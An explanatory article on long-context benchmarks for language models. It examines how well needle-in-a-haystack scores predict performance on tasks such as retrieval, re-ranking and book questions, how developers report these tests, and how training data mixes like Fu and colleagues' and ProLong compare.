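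Xiao and colleagues also tested the synthetic half of Oolong, which asks models to classify and count many short texts. Its correlation with the realistic benchmarks was only 0.17. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 11 models, but this test, like variable tracking, was demanding and still predicted realistic performance less well than a lookup task did.

How well a needle score predicts performance also depends on the applied task. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several variants of Qwen3-14B on records of AI agents at work. Across five variants, scores on MRCR, the harder needle-like test from OpenAI, had a correlation of ρ = 0.72 with scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, but correlated negatively with scores on coding benchmarks. This makes some sense, since searching the web mostly involves finding things, while writing code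 requires many other skills.

Five variants is a very small sample, though. Peng and colleagues also report a rank correlation (ρ) of 1.00 between gains on a multi-key needle task and gains on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, based on four training settings. Four settings can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and more often if the researchers had compared several pairs of tests. They reasonably describe the result as exploratory.

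### Does a low score predict failure?

A high needle score doesn't guarantee good results on applied tasks, but it might still be necessary for them. If it were, developers could safely rule out any model that failed the needle test and spend their money testing the rest.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is an apparent counterexample, with 36.2 on the needle test and the best RAG and re-ranking scores of the seven models, but the 36.2 almost certainly doesn't measure its ability to find a needle. Its score was 96 or higher up to 32K tokens and then dropped to 34.0 at 64K, which is strange for a model with a window of 2 million tokens. Another table in the same paper gives it 45.3 at 128K instead of 36.2. At that length it scored 91.0 on the harder recall set, and it scored 100 on two ∞Bench tasks, finding a pass-key and finding a number, that are essentially needle tests. Refusals, like Claude 2.1's on the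 sandwich question, or a fault in the set-up could explain this pattern, but the cause is unclear.

One bad score like this can greatly lower a correlation. Across the seven models in the table, the needle test has a ρ of 0.13 with re-ranking. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 100, ρ would be 0.61. With 35 models the effect is much smaller, perhaps 0.05, but that would still be about half the gap between the needle test and the recall set.

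Qwen2 57B had a needle score of 36.0, almost the same as Gemini's, and in its case the low score reflected a real failure. It got 5.9 on the recall set and close to zero on re-ranking and citations. Alibaba had trained it on inputs of up to 32K tokens, and it relied on a mathematical adjustment to handle longer ones. So a low needle score is a reason to run a second retrieval test before drawing any conclusion.

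A genuine low score does seem to rule out some tasks. In HELMET's full results, every model that scored below 20 on the recall set at 128K scored below 2 on re-ranking. Most of these models had never trained on inputs that long, so their failure at both is unsurprising. But models with low recall scores can still do well on other tasks. Mistral Nemo, which has an advertised window of 128K, scored 14.6 on the recall set, 0.0 on re-ranking and 84.0 on many-shot learning, where it beat GPT-4o mini. Ministral 8B had nearly the same scores. HELMET arranges the many-shot examples in rounds that each include every label once, so a model that can't use the distant text can still find examples of each label near the end.

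The clearest separation between recall and another ability comes from *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). A model with full attention looks back at every earlier token, which gets slower as the text grows. The paper's model attends only to the latest 8K tokens. After each 1K tokens, it also takes a small training step on the text it has just read, which leaves a trace of that text in its parameters. With 3 billion parameters and 128K-token inputs, it predicted the text of books better than a model with full attention.

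Its recall was very poor. The table shows how often the models found a planted pass-key and, for comparison, the share of the input that an 8K window covers.

| Input length | Full attention | 8K window with training steps | 8K window only | Share of input in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 100% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 32K | 100% | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| 64K | 100% | 13% | 13% | 12.5% |
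| 128K | 99% | 6% | 7% | 6.25% |

The last three columns are almost the same. The model evidently found the pass-key only when it was in the last 8K tokens, so the training steps preserved essentially nothing of earlier pass-keys. Yet among the designs that Tandon and colleagues compared, those steps took the windowed model from worst to best at predicting text at 128K, an improvement that the needle scores did not reflect.

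Tandon and colleagues explain that their method works by compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant, such as a needle. Perhaps a fact that mattered to the plot of a book would survive better than a random pass-key. The prediction scores don't settle this, because most of the model's advantage came from tokens early in the input, and near the end it was only slightly ahead of full attention. The researchers also worked with base models and did not test them on summaries, citations or questions about documents. A recall rate of 6% would rule this model out for looking up a clause number in a long contract, but a developer would have to test its summaries to learn whether it could summarize a novel.

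## Long-context tests reported for current models

Most buyers can't test every model's summaries and citations themselves, so they depend on the scores developers publish. In 2023 and 2024, those scores came mostly from synthetic tests. Since then, the published tests have become more varied and harder to compare.

The table gives examples. Mai and Attia (*HELM Long Context*, 2025) collected the information in the first five rows while building a leaderboard at Stanford University. The other rows come from 2026 reports on models by Anthropic and SAGEA, a smaller company.

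| Model | Context window | Long-input tests reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro and Nova Lite (Amazon) | 300K | Kamradt's needle test; story summaries from ZeroSCROLLS |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 1M | an internal version of MRCR |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10M | a needle test (version not stated); translating a rare language after reading a book about it |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1M | MRCR; GraphWalks |
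| Palmyra X5 (Writer) | 1M | MRCR |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 1M | GraphWalks |
| SAGE Celer 2.6 (SAGEA) | 256K | needle test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1M | ProgramBench, a coding test |

Mai and Attia call the 2025 results "neither comprehensive nor comparable". MRCR and the needle test both have several versions, and outsiders had no access to the version Google used.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presented a million-token window and claimed better long-context comprehension. Some more recent announcements hardly mention long inputs. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) leads with results in mathematics, puzzles and computer work. Neither OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* nor Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on long context. Yet TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra a window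 of 1,050,000 tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 one of 1M.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) audits four flagship releases with long context windows. The main result tables for all four included coding benchmarks and agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools, but none included a score from a needle test, RULER or the LongBench family.

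### MRCR: the sixth riddle about cars

Google introduced MRCR (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution) in its Gemini 1.5 report, and OpenAI later released an open version. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short texts, such as a formal letter about erasers, and an assistant writes them. Several requests are identical, so the user might ask for a riddle about cars six or more times and get a different one each time. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat, say, the sixth riddle about cars with a random string of letters in front of it.

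A program does the scoring. If the random string is missing, the reply gets 0. Otherwise the program compares the reply with the correct text, character by character:

similarity = 2M / (L₁ + L₂)

M is the number of characters in the matching stretches, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two texts. If both texts are 200 characters long and 150 characters match, the reply scores 300/400, or 0.75.

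Finding the riddles about cars is easy retrieval, since the final question repeats the wording of the earlier requests. Copying out the right riddle is also close to what a needle test measures. Counting is harder. Nothing in the sixth riddle marks it as the sixth, so the model has to locate the five before it and keep them in order. Those five are also distractors, and the question's wording doesn't distinguish them from the right one.

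A low average score could come from miscounting, careless copying or ignored instructions, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which. A model that finds the right riddle but forgets the random string gets 0, while a model that perfectly copies the wrong riddle may get a little credit for phrases that the two riddles share.

### GraphWalks: following links

In GraphWalks, an OpenAI test, the model gets a long list of one-way links between named points, or nodes, and has to trace a route through them. In the version Anthropic has reported, the model does a breadth-first search, which starts at one node and works outward a step at a time.

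Suppose a list of links reads C → E, A → B, B → D, A → C, D → F, and the task is to name the nodes exactly two steps from A. The model first finds every link that starts at A, which gives B and C. It then finds every link that starts at B or C, which gives the answer, D and E. If the list also contained C → B, the model would have to exclude B, because B is only one step from A.

The list gives C → E before A → C, so someone reading from top to bottom would pass C → E before learning that C mattered, and would have to go back for it. Mai and Attia note that, unlike other tasks with several steps, this one can't be solved in a single pass through the input.

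Each lookup is plain retrieval, much like finding a key in HELMET's JSON task, but only the first key is in the question. The model gets the others from its own earlier lookups and has to keep track of which nodes it has already reached. If every node has three outgoing links and no two routes meet, a search three steps deep takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 lookups and turns up 39 links. A model that finds each link 99% of the time, with independent errors, would find all 39 in about 68% of searches (0.99³⁹).

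Scores at a million tokens are far from saturated, and related models still differ by several points. A Hacker News summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, gives 79.4% for Mythos 5, 74.3% for Mythos Preview and 68.1% for Opus 4.8.

### Coding as a long-context test

Three months later, the long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered only ProgramBench. A model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way, without the internet or tools that recover the original code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to large systems such as the SQLite database. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests, a sign that those tests were unreliable. On the rest, Fable 5.1 passed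 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%.

Anthropic doesn't explain in that section why it left out GraphWalks. It says it chose ProgramBench because the runs cover a range of context lengths up to the full million tokens and because the tasks resemble what customers do. Both are good reasons to run the test, and a buyer who wants a coding agent may learn more from it than from any needle score.

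ProgramBench doesn't isolate the ability to use a long input. Anthropic reports one average across all context lengths, so a reader can't tell whether the model does worse as its window fills. A model may also fail because it can't work out how the program behaves, which would be hard at any context length. And much of an agent's context consists of its own code and test results, some of which it can look up again if it loses track of them.

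In Anthropic's own experiments, a team of five agents, each limited to a million tokens, reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent that could start helpers got the highest final score. When dividing a task among several context windows improves the result, the task probably doesn't depend much on holding everything in one.

The launch post for Fable 5 describes an evaluation that is even further from a reading test. Under the heading of memory and long context, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 played the card game *Slay the Spire* with access to notes it saved in files, and that the notes improved its play three times more than they improved Opus 4.8's. This is useful evidence about how well a model decides what to write down, but the files were outside the context window until the model opened them.

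### Stanford's leaderboard

Mai and Attia wanted scores that buyers could compare, so they ran the same five tasks on eleven models from five companies. They looked for recent, relevant benchmarks with very long inputs, and preferred those that weren't yet saturated. Two tasks come from RULER and require either one passage or several from a long set of documents. Another two, from ∞Bench, are multiple-choice questions about novels and summaries of novels. The fifth is MRCR. The table shows five of the models, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

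| Model | One-passage questions | Multi-passage questions | Novel questions | Novel summaries | MRCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88 | 70 | 97 | 17.4 | 21.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 55 | 87 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 52.7 |
| Palmyra X5 | 78 | 57 | 87 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 52.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68 | 47 | 85 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Nova Pro | 59 | 37 | 79 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 39.2 |

Differences in the mean come mostly from the two document-question tasks, which account for 63% of the gap between first-place GPT-4.1 and last-place Nova Pro. The summary scores are so close together that they barely affect the ranking. Mai and Attia graded the summaries with ROUGE, which HELMET's developers had abandoned for the same reason. Llama 4 Scout, eighth overall, got the best summary score.

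∞Bench's questions about novels may be easier than they look. The benchmark replaces character names, but the sample question that Mai and Attia print is about dinosaurs, and its text still mentions InGen, the company in *Jurassic Park*.

The low MRCR scores are also hard to interpret because the reference answer in the example that Mai and Attia print breaks off mid-word, less than halfway through the riddle. If their program compared replies with similarly shortened references, a complete and correct reply would get only about 0.65. The cut may affect only the printed example, but it is a reason not to read a score of 25.6 as "right a quarter of the time".

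The new leaderboard ranked the eleven models in a similar order to Stanford's leaderboard for general capabilities (ρ = 0.90), so it adds little to what a buyer could have learned from the general one. Each task also had only 100 prompts, so GPT-4.1's three-point lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash on one-passage questions could easily be due to chance.

Mai and Attia limited inputs to 128K words so that every model could accept them, a small fraction of the 10 million tokens advertised for Llama 4 Scout. Testing a full window is expensive for outsiders. At TrustList's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, including the surcharge on very long requests, one prompt of 922,000 tokens costs about $14.75. A set of 100 costs nearly $1,500, compared with about $100 for the same number of prompts at 128K tokens.

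### The fading of "lost in the middle"

"Lost in the Middle," a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models overlook the middle of a long input. In its question-answering test, the model gets a question and a fixed set of documents, only one of which contains the answer. The others are Wikipedia passages retrieved by searching for the same question. The tester changes only the position of the answer document. A plot of accuracy against position is roughly U-shaped. *"Lost in the Middle" Replicates*, a post about rerunning the test with ten documents on the older model Llama 2 7B, confirms the pattern, though its author thought the curve looked more like the Nike swoosh.

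In *Make It Show Its Work First*, Bryson (2026) explains why this matters with the example of three vendor contracts, about 90 pages in all, pasted into one prompt. If the question is which contract has the shortest notice period, the deciding clause may be on page 23 of the second one.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, checked whether this result and 49 other widely cited findings still hold. They reran each paper's set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to the size of the effect to estimate what share of the original effect remained in September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less remained.

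| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | missing facts in the middle of long inputs; inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | trouble with two-hop questions; trouble with instructions spread over several turns |
| Persists | 8 | mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | judges' preference for their own writing |

This is better evidence of progress than another perfect needle score, because the original test used real questions and distractors on the same topic. But an "expired" effect may not be zero in every model. If accuracy in the 2023 test fell by 20 points in the middle, a fitted drop of 4 points would count as expired. Queen and Zou also note that an effect can remain strong in individual models.

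The retest also provides little evidence about inputs that fill a current window. Ten or twenty paragraph-length passages come to a few thousand tokens, less than 1% of a million-token window. Weakness in the middle is a difference in accuracy between positions, so it can disappear without accuracy being high. A model that gets 65% right wherever the answer sits does not have this weakness, while a model that gets 90% at the ends and 70% in the middle does, even though it is more accurate at all of these positions.

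Position still matters when the model has to solve a problem in the middle of a long input as well as find it. *Positional Failures* tested nine models, including four newer releases, on school math problems and multiple-choice science questions placed at different points in filler text. Accuracy could drop sharply when the problem moved from the end of the input to the middle, and the drop grew with the length of the text. A model may be able to copy a fact from the middle of its input but have more trouble working on a problem there.

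In applied tasks, the position of the evidence is only one source of difficulty. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) reproduced the position tests on current models, then used a real search program to choose the documents. The effects of document order and input size depended heavily on search quality and on which model read the results, so conclusions from controlled tests didn't always carry over. Small sets of questions could also hide or exaggerate the effect of order.

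Many applied tasks involve two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, or instructions spread over several turns, though neither is specific to long inputs. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes tests by Philippe Laban's team on six kinds of task, including coding, math and summarization. The team gave models the same information either in one prompt or in pieces over several messages. Splitting the information lowered performance by 33% for the newer models, compared with 39% for earlier ones. Length can't be the main reason for the drop, since both conditions contained the same information.

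Queen and Zou's results are also a reason to be cautious about older benchmark scores. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on their work, Turner (2026) criticizes an April 2026 study for drawing broad conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Many of the models in HELMET's published results are just as old, so current models probably do better on its applied tasks, but it is hard to say how much better when developers don't report scores on those tasks.

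### A needle score as a recommendation

Some developers still present a needle score as evidence that a model is ready for document work. In *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card*, Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026) describe a family of SAGEA models with up to 27 billion parameters. They hid a sentence among Wikipedia articles, legal texts and technical documentation, at 15 positions for each length from 8K to 256K tokens, and averaged three runs. The largest model found 98.1% of the needles overall and 94.0% at 256K.

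Jha and colleagues conclude from these results that the model is "suitable for long-document workflows", including legal review, research synthesis and analysis of code spread over many files. The needle test is the only long-input test they score separately. The company's composite benchmark includes some long-context synthesis, but their comparison tables combine it with math, tool use and speed in a single score.

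Jha and colleagues acknowledge that contrived insertions can distort the results of needle tests. In one of their tests, the needle was a recommendation about the temperature for storing honey, hidden among documents about distributed systems and compilers. The model found it, and added in its answer that the recommendation looked out of place and might be a test or a joke.

The 94.0% score would be a weak basis for the recommendation even if finding a clause in a contract were as easy as finding the honey sentence. The score comes from 45 prompts (15 positions, three runs each), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 98%.

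## A data recipe judged by two evaluations

Developers also rely on needle scores earlier, when they decide what text to train a model on. In 2024, Fu and colleagues used them to develop a data recipe for extending a 4K window to 128K tokens. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao and colleagues at Princeton later trained a newer model on the same recipe and gave it HELMET tasks as well as a needle test. The model got a perfect needle score but did worse on re-ranking and questions about books than a model trained on the group's own data mix.

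### More long documents from the same sources

Fu and colleagues worked with LLaMA-2, a family of base models that Meta had trained on inputs of at most 4K tokens. They suspected that ordinary pretraining had already taught these models most of the skill of using long inputs, and that training on a small amount of long text would extend it. Some developers seemed to assume that such a model had to learn the skill almost from scratch, and Xiong and colleagues had used about 400 billion tokens of further training.

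The text came from SlimPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for the first LLaMA models. It is 82% web pages and 4.5% each code, Wikipedia and books, with scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts making up the rest. About 30% of the documents are longer than 4K tokens.

The easiest way to get more long text is to add books, as some earlier projects had done, but this also changes the subject matter. Fu and colleagues instead raised the share of long documents within each source from about 30% to about 70% and kept each source's share of the total fixed. Books still made up 4.5% of the mix and web pages 82%, but a larger share of each was long.

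They joined the documents into sequences of 80K tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 64K for the 13-billion one, and adjusted the setting that controls how the models encode positions. Training the smaller model on 5 billion tokens took about five days on eight A100 GPUs. They estimated the cost at about 1% of Xiong and colleagues' budget.

To compare mixes, they measured loss separately for each source and treated a change of more than 0.01 as significant. Adding books lowered the loss on short passages from books by 0.175, but raised it by 0.029 on code and by 0.016 on one of the two web sources. With their own recipe, loss didn't rise by more than 0.008 on any source. These results are a good argument for keeping the sources in proportion, and they don't depend on the needle test.

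### What the needle test caught

The needle test mattered for a different choice, whether to add long documents at all. Fu and colleagues trained two copies of the 7B model on sequences of the same length, one with the original SlimPajama mix and one with long documents added. Their losses were very close. On text beyond the first 4K tokens, the average loss, weighted by each of the seven sources' share of the mix, was about 0.011 lower with the added long documents, so perplexity was about 1.1% lower. That barely exceeds their threshold for a significant change. On the needle test, however, the model trained on the original mix did badly and the other did well.

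A developer who looked only at loss would have had little reason to add long documents. The two models also shared a base model and a training method, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing products from different companies.

Later work supports their distrust of loss. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with small differences in internal design. They used the same data for all of them and extended every window in the same way. Differences in loss during the extension accounted for only 6% of the variation in the models' HELMET scores. (They used only the HELMET tasks that don't need long answers.)

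Fu and colleagues also used needle scores to decide how much data was enough:

| Tokens of further training | Retrieval by the 7B model |
|---|---|
| 100–300 million | loss still falling |
| 500 million–1 billion | fairly good up to 80K tokens, poor beyond |
| 5 billion | good up to 80K, and extends toward 128K |
| 10 billion | extension beyond 80K starts to weaken |

They concluded that 500 million tokens are enough to reach most of the retrieval accuracy, which fits their idea that the model already had the skill. But this result only covers finding a planted sentence. A model could reach its best needle score after 5 billion tokens and still be improving at other tasks.

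### Needles and novels

Fu and colleagues included a more realistic test, the ∞Bench questions about novels. They had tried other ∞Bench tasks, but base models often failed to follow the instructions. The table shows every model for which they report both scores.

| Model | Training length | Needle score | Novel questions at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 13B | 64K | 90.0 | 31.1 |
| Fu and colleagues, 7B | 80K | 88.0 | 27.4 |
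| GPT-4 Turbo | 128K window | 87.1 | 37.4 |
| LongLoRA 7B | 100K | 70.0 | 24.3 |
| YaRN Mistral 7B | 128K | 57.4 | 26.3 |
| LongLoRA 13B | 64K | 54.1 | 24.6 |

The 7B model slightly outscored GPT-4 Turbo on needles but was 10 points behind on novels. It beat YaRN Mistral by 30.6 points on needles but by only 1.1 on novels. Judged by needle scores alone, the 7B model and GPT-4 Turbo would look about equally good, and YaRN Mistral far worse.

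The different base models complicate the comparison with YaRN Mistral. Mistral 7B was stronger than LLaMA-2 7B, and on MMLU, an exam of short knowledge questions, YaRN Mistral scored 59.4 and Fu and colleagues' model scored 43.3. YaRN Mistral's greater general ability may have made up for much of its weak retrieval. If so, better retrieval added more than 1.1 points, and the scores on the novels understate what the recipe achieved.

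Both LongLoRA models started from LLaMA-2, and the smaller one scored 15.9 points higher on needles but 0.3 points lower on novels. They differ in size and training length, so this comparison is also confounded.

Fu and colleagues write that their gains on needle tests translate into gains on novels, and the rankings partly support this. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the needle and novel columns is ρ = 0.66, close to the 0.63 that Yen and colleagues found with 35 models. Both models from Fu and colleagues also beat the other open models on novels. But the size of a model's lead on needles predicted very little about the size of its lead on novels.

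GPT-4 Turbo's score of 87.1 may also be too low a target, because the forum rerun of Kamradt's test suggested that the set-up caused some of the model's misses.

### The same recipe on Llama 3

Gao and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-3-8B, a later Meta base model with an 8K window. They trained it on 5 billion tokens of the SlimPajama mix with extra long documents, then fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of short conversations. The model scored 100 on the needle test and 95.8 on HELMET's JSON lookup task, but 52.1 on RAG and 23.1 on re-ranking.

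Those last two figures are hard to interpret alone, so the table compares the model with two of Meta's own long-context models. The HELMET figures are averages over inputs of 32K and 64K tokens, so they are higher than the 128K results for the same models.

| Model | Needle | JSON lookup | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with Fu and colleagues' recipe | 100 | 95.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 99.4 | 37.0 |
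| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 49.2 |

The needle test can't separate these models, the lookup task barely does, and re-ranking separates them clearly. But the data mix may not explain the 14-point gap between the first two rows, because Meta gave Llama 3.1 about 800 billion tokens of long-context training, 160 times as much as the reproduction used, and did its own fine-tuning. The table does show that a needle score can stay at 100 despite such a large difference in training.

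Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested copies of the model saved partway through training on the 5 billion tokens. RAG and re-ranking scores kept improving as training went on. They conclude that the 500 million tokens Fu and colleagues found sufficient for retrieval are not enough for a wider set of tasks.

It's harder to say how much of the perfect needle score came from the recipe. Bertsch and colleagues used the same data and method to extend models with different internal designs, and the models' HELMET scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The Llama 3 design was one of the best, and responded far better to the extension than the Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 designs. The researchers pretrained these models on only 140 billion tokens, far fewer than usual. Still, Llama 3 seems unusually easy to extend, so another base model might not have reached 100 with the same data.

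The switch to Llama 3 also weakens one reason for the recipe. Fu and colleagues chose SlimPajama because it resembles the text on which Meta pretrained the LLaMA models, so further training wouldn't shift a model away from what it had already learned. Meta never disclosed Llama 3's pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can match its proportions. On five tests with short inputs, Llama-3-8B averaged 66.0 before the extra training and 64.1 after. The reproduction is a fair test of the published dataset but a less fair test of the principle that a developer should keep the original mix.

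### Equal amounts of data

Gao and colleagues also compared the recipe with their own, changing only the data. Both models started from Llama-3-8B, trained on 5 billion tokens with the same settings, and then went through the same fine-tuning.

In Gao and colleagues' mix, 60% of the tokens came from long documents, split equally between books and code repositories, with each project's files joined into one document. The other 40% came from high-quality short texts. Gao and colleagues counted a document as long only if it had at least 64K tokens, while Fu and colleagues' long documents started at 4K. Very long documents are rare in most of SlimPajama. C4, one of its web sources, makes up 15% of the mix but contains less than 0.1 billion tokens from documents of 64K or more, compared with 33.2 billion in the books.

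| Category (32K and 64K inputs) | Fu and colleagues' mix | Gao and colleagues' mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON lookup | 95.8 | 96.0 | 0.2 |
| RAG | 52.1 | 54.9 | 2.8 |
| Re-ranking | 23.1 | 29.4 | 6.3 |
| Many-shot learning | 72.0 | 73.9 | 1.9 |
| Questions about books | 31.0 | 35.7 | 4.7 |
| Summaries of legal cases | 37.0 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.6 | 2.8 |
| Short inputs, before fine-tuning | 64.1 | 65.5 | 1.4 |
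| Short inputs, after fine-tuning | 65.4 | 67.5 | 2.1 |

A developer who ran only the lookup task would have judged the mixes equal. Gao and colleagues' mix was ahead in every other category, and re-ranking and book questions account for about two-thirds of its total lead on long inputs. It also hurt performance on short inputs less.

This comparison can't show why the mix was better. The two datasets differ in their sources, their definition of a long document and the quality of their short texts, and any of these could be responsible. Gao and colleagues also chose the settings used for both datasets. For example, they prevented the model from attending across the boundary between two unrelated documents in one sequence, while Fu and colleagues had packed documents together without regard to boundaries.

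### Is 2.8 points a real difference?

Two training runs with the same data don't give exactly the same score, because chance affects details such as the order of the documents. To measure this variation, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, extended Qwen2.5-3B's context window to 128K tokens with nine different ways of choosing data, and trained each version three times. For a given choice of data, the standard deviation of the HELMET average was typically about 0.5 points.

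If the same held here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 (0.5 × √2). The 2.8-point lead is about four times that, so it probably isn't due to luck in training. Individual categories are noisier. Jia and colleagues averaged five categories, so if the categories vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.5 for the average implies about 1.1 for each category, and about 1.6 for the difference between two runs in one category. By that standard, the gaps in re-ranking and book questions are probably real, the gap in RAG is borderline, and the gaps in many-shot learning and summaries could easily be noise. These are rough estimates, since Jia and colleagues used a smaller model and tested it without fine-tuning.

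A bigger concern is that Gao and colleagues chose their mix because it had the best average on these same tasks at these same lengths. The best score among many candidates usually owes a little to luck, so the winning mix would tend to score slightly lower on fresh tests. The mixes they rejected scored between 50.9 and 53.8, a range that includes Fu and colleagues' 51.8. The comparison uses HELMET tasks to score one recipe tuned for needle tests and another tuned for those same HELMET tasks.

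Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their settings with HELMET and then checking the result on RULER, which they had held back. Their best method of selecting documents beat a random choice of long documents by 4.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to their development tasks. They ran their final model on tests they hadn't used in development, but they report no such check for the matched comparison.

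Gains from a data mix may also fail to carry over to another model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose uses include code completion, describes an attempt to reproduce the benefits of Longmino, the long-document mix for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Adding Longmino lowered RULER scores by 2 to 3 points at every length, a drop about as large as Gao and colleagues' lead, and most mixes gave very similar results.

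So Gao and colleagues' mix was probably better for Llama-3-8B, mostly at ranking passages and answering questions about books. The mix's advantage is much less certain for a different base model.

### ProLong against Llama 3.1

Gao and colleagues then trained their final model, ProLong, on far more data. They started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and trained it on 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64K and another 20 billion in sequences of up to 512K. The training took about 14,400 hours on H100 GPUs, compared with roughly 960 hours on the older A100s for Fu and colleagues' 7B model. Even so, 40 billion tokens is only 5% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

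The table compares ProLong with Llama 3.1 8B on inputs of 128K tokens.

| Test | ProLong | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| RAG | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| Many-shot learning | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| Re-ranking | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| Long-document questions | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Summaries | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| Citations | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| **HELMET average** | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| **RULER average** | 71.9 | 81.3 |
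| **∞Bench average** | 48.0 | 46.7 |

ProLong beat Llama 3.1 in six of HELMET's seven categories. The exception in Gao and colleagues' table is citations, where both models did very badly, although they name summaries instead. Re-ranking accounted for over 40% of ProLong's net lead. On RULER's synthetic tasks, Llama 3.1 was ahead by 9.4 points. Someone choosing between the two models would pick ProLong based on HELMET and Llama 3.1 based on RULER.

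Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to RULER and ∞Bench covering too narrow a range of tasks and using noisy metrics. They cite implausible rankings as evidence. On RULER, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 65.3 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.8, both below the 8B Llama.

RULER's narrow coverage is a fair criticism, but its implausible rankings are weaker evidence against it. HELMET also has an implausible ranking, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet below Llama 3.1 8B. And when Hsieh and colleagues ran RULER, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4 at 128K, 29 points higher than in Gao and colleagues' run. The lower score may therefore come from the prompts or set-up in Gao and colleagues' run, or from a different version of the model. If so, it is a reason to be careful with the other scores from that run, including ProLong's, but not to distrust RULER in general.

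RULER averages also varied little when Jia and colleagues repeated their training runs, typically by less than 0.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for HELMET. RULER could still have a systematic error, such as marking a correct reply as wrong because of its format.

Gao and colleagues also write that the results on RULER and ∞Bench "further verify the strength of ProLong", which is hard to reconcile with its 9.4-point deficit on RULER. ProLong did win on ∞Bench, by 1.3 points, but its whole lead came from one task, looking up a value in a long list of keys and values, on which it scored 92.8 and Llama 3.1 scored 55.0. Without that task, Llama 3.1 has the higher average, 45.6 to 42.4. The task closely resembles a needle test, although Gao and colleagues developed ProLong's recipe as an alternative to tuning on needle tests.

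NoCha provides some support for ProLong that is more independent, because NoCha's creators keep the test questions private and did the scoring themselves. On novels shorter than 75K tokens, ProLong got 28.4% of the claim pairs right, compared with 17.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. But random guessing would get 25%, so ProLong did about as well as chance, and most of its lead comes from Llama 3.1 scoring below chance.

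### An outside test

In *NExtLong*, a paper on a different way of building long training documents, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the base versions of both models, before the final fine-tuning, and averaged the scores over five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens.

| Test | ProLong base | Llama 3.1 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 87.0 | 83.2 |
| RAG | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Many-shot learning | 79.2 | 71.4 |
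| Re-ranking | 31.7 | 29.1 |
| Long-document questions | 24.7 | 37.4 |
| RULER | 78.6 | 84.2 |
| Printed average | 60.3 | 61.1 |

Llama 3.1 leads slightly on the printed average, but that figure can be reproduced only by counting RULER as a sixth category alongside HELMET's five. Averaging only the five HELMET categories gives 56.7 for ProLong and 56.5 for Llama 3.1, which is effectively a tie. Which model ranks first therefore depends on whether the average includes RULER, a choice few readers would notice.

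Gao, Wu and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat both models, so they had no obvious reason to favor either. Their results confirm that Llama 3.1 does better on RULER but not that ProLong does better on HELMET, though the team tested different versions of the models over a different range of lengths. For instance, ProLong's big deficit on long-document questions doesn't appear in the fine-tuned models, where ProLong was slightly ahead at 128K.

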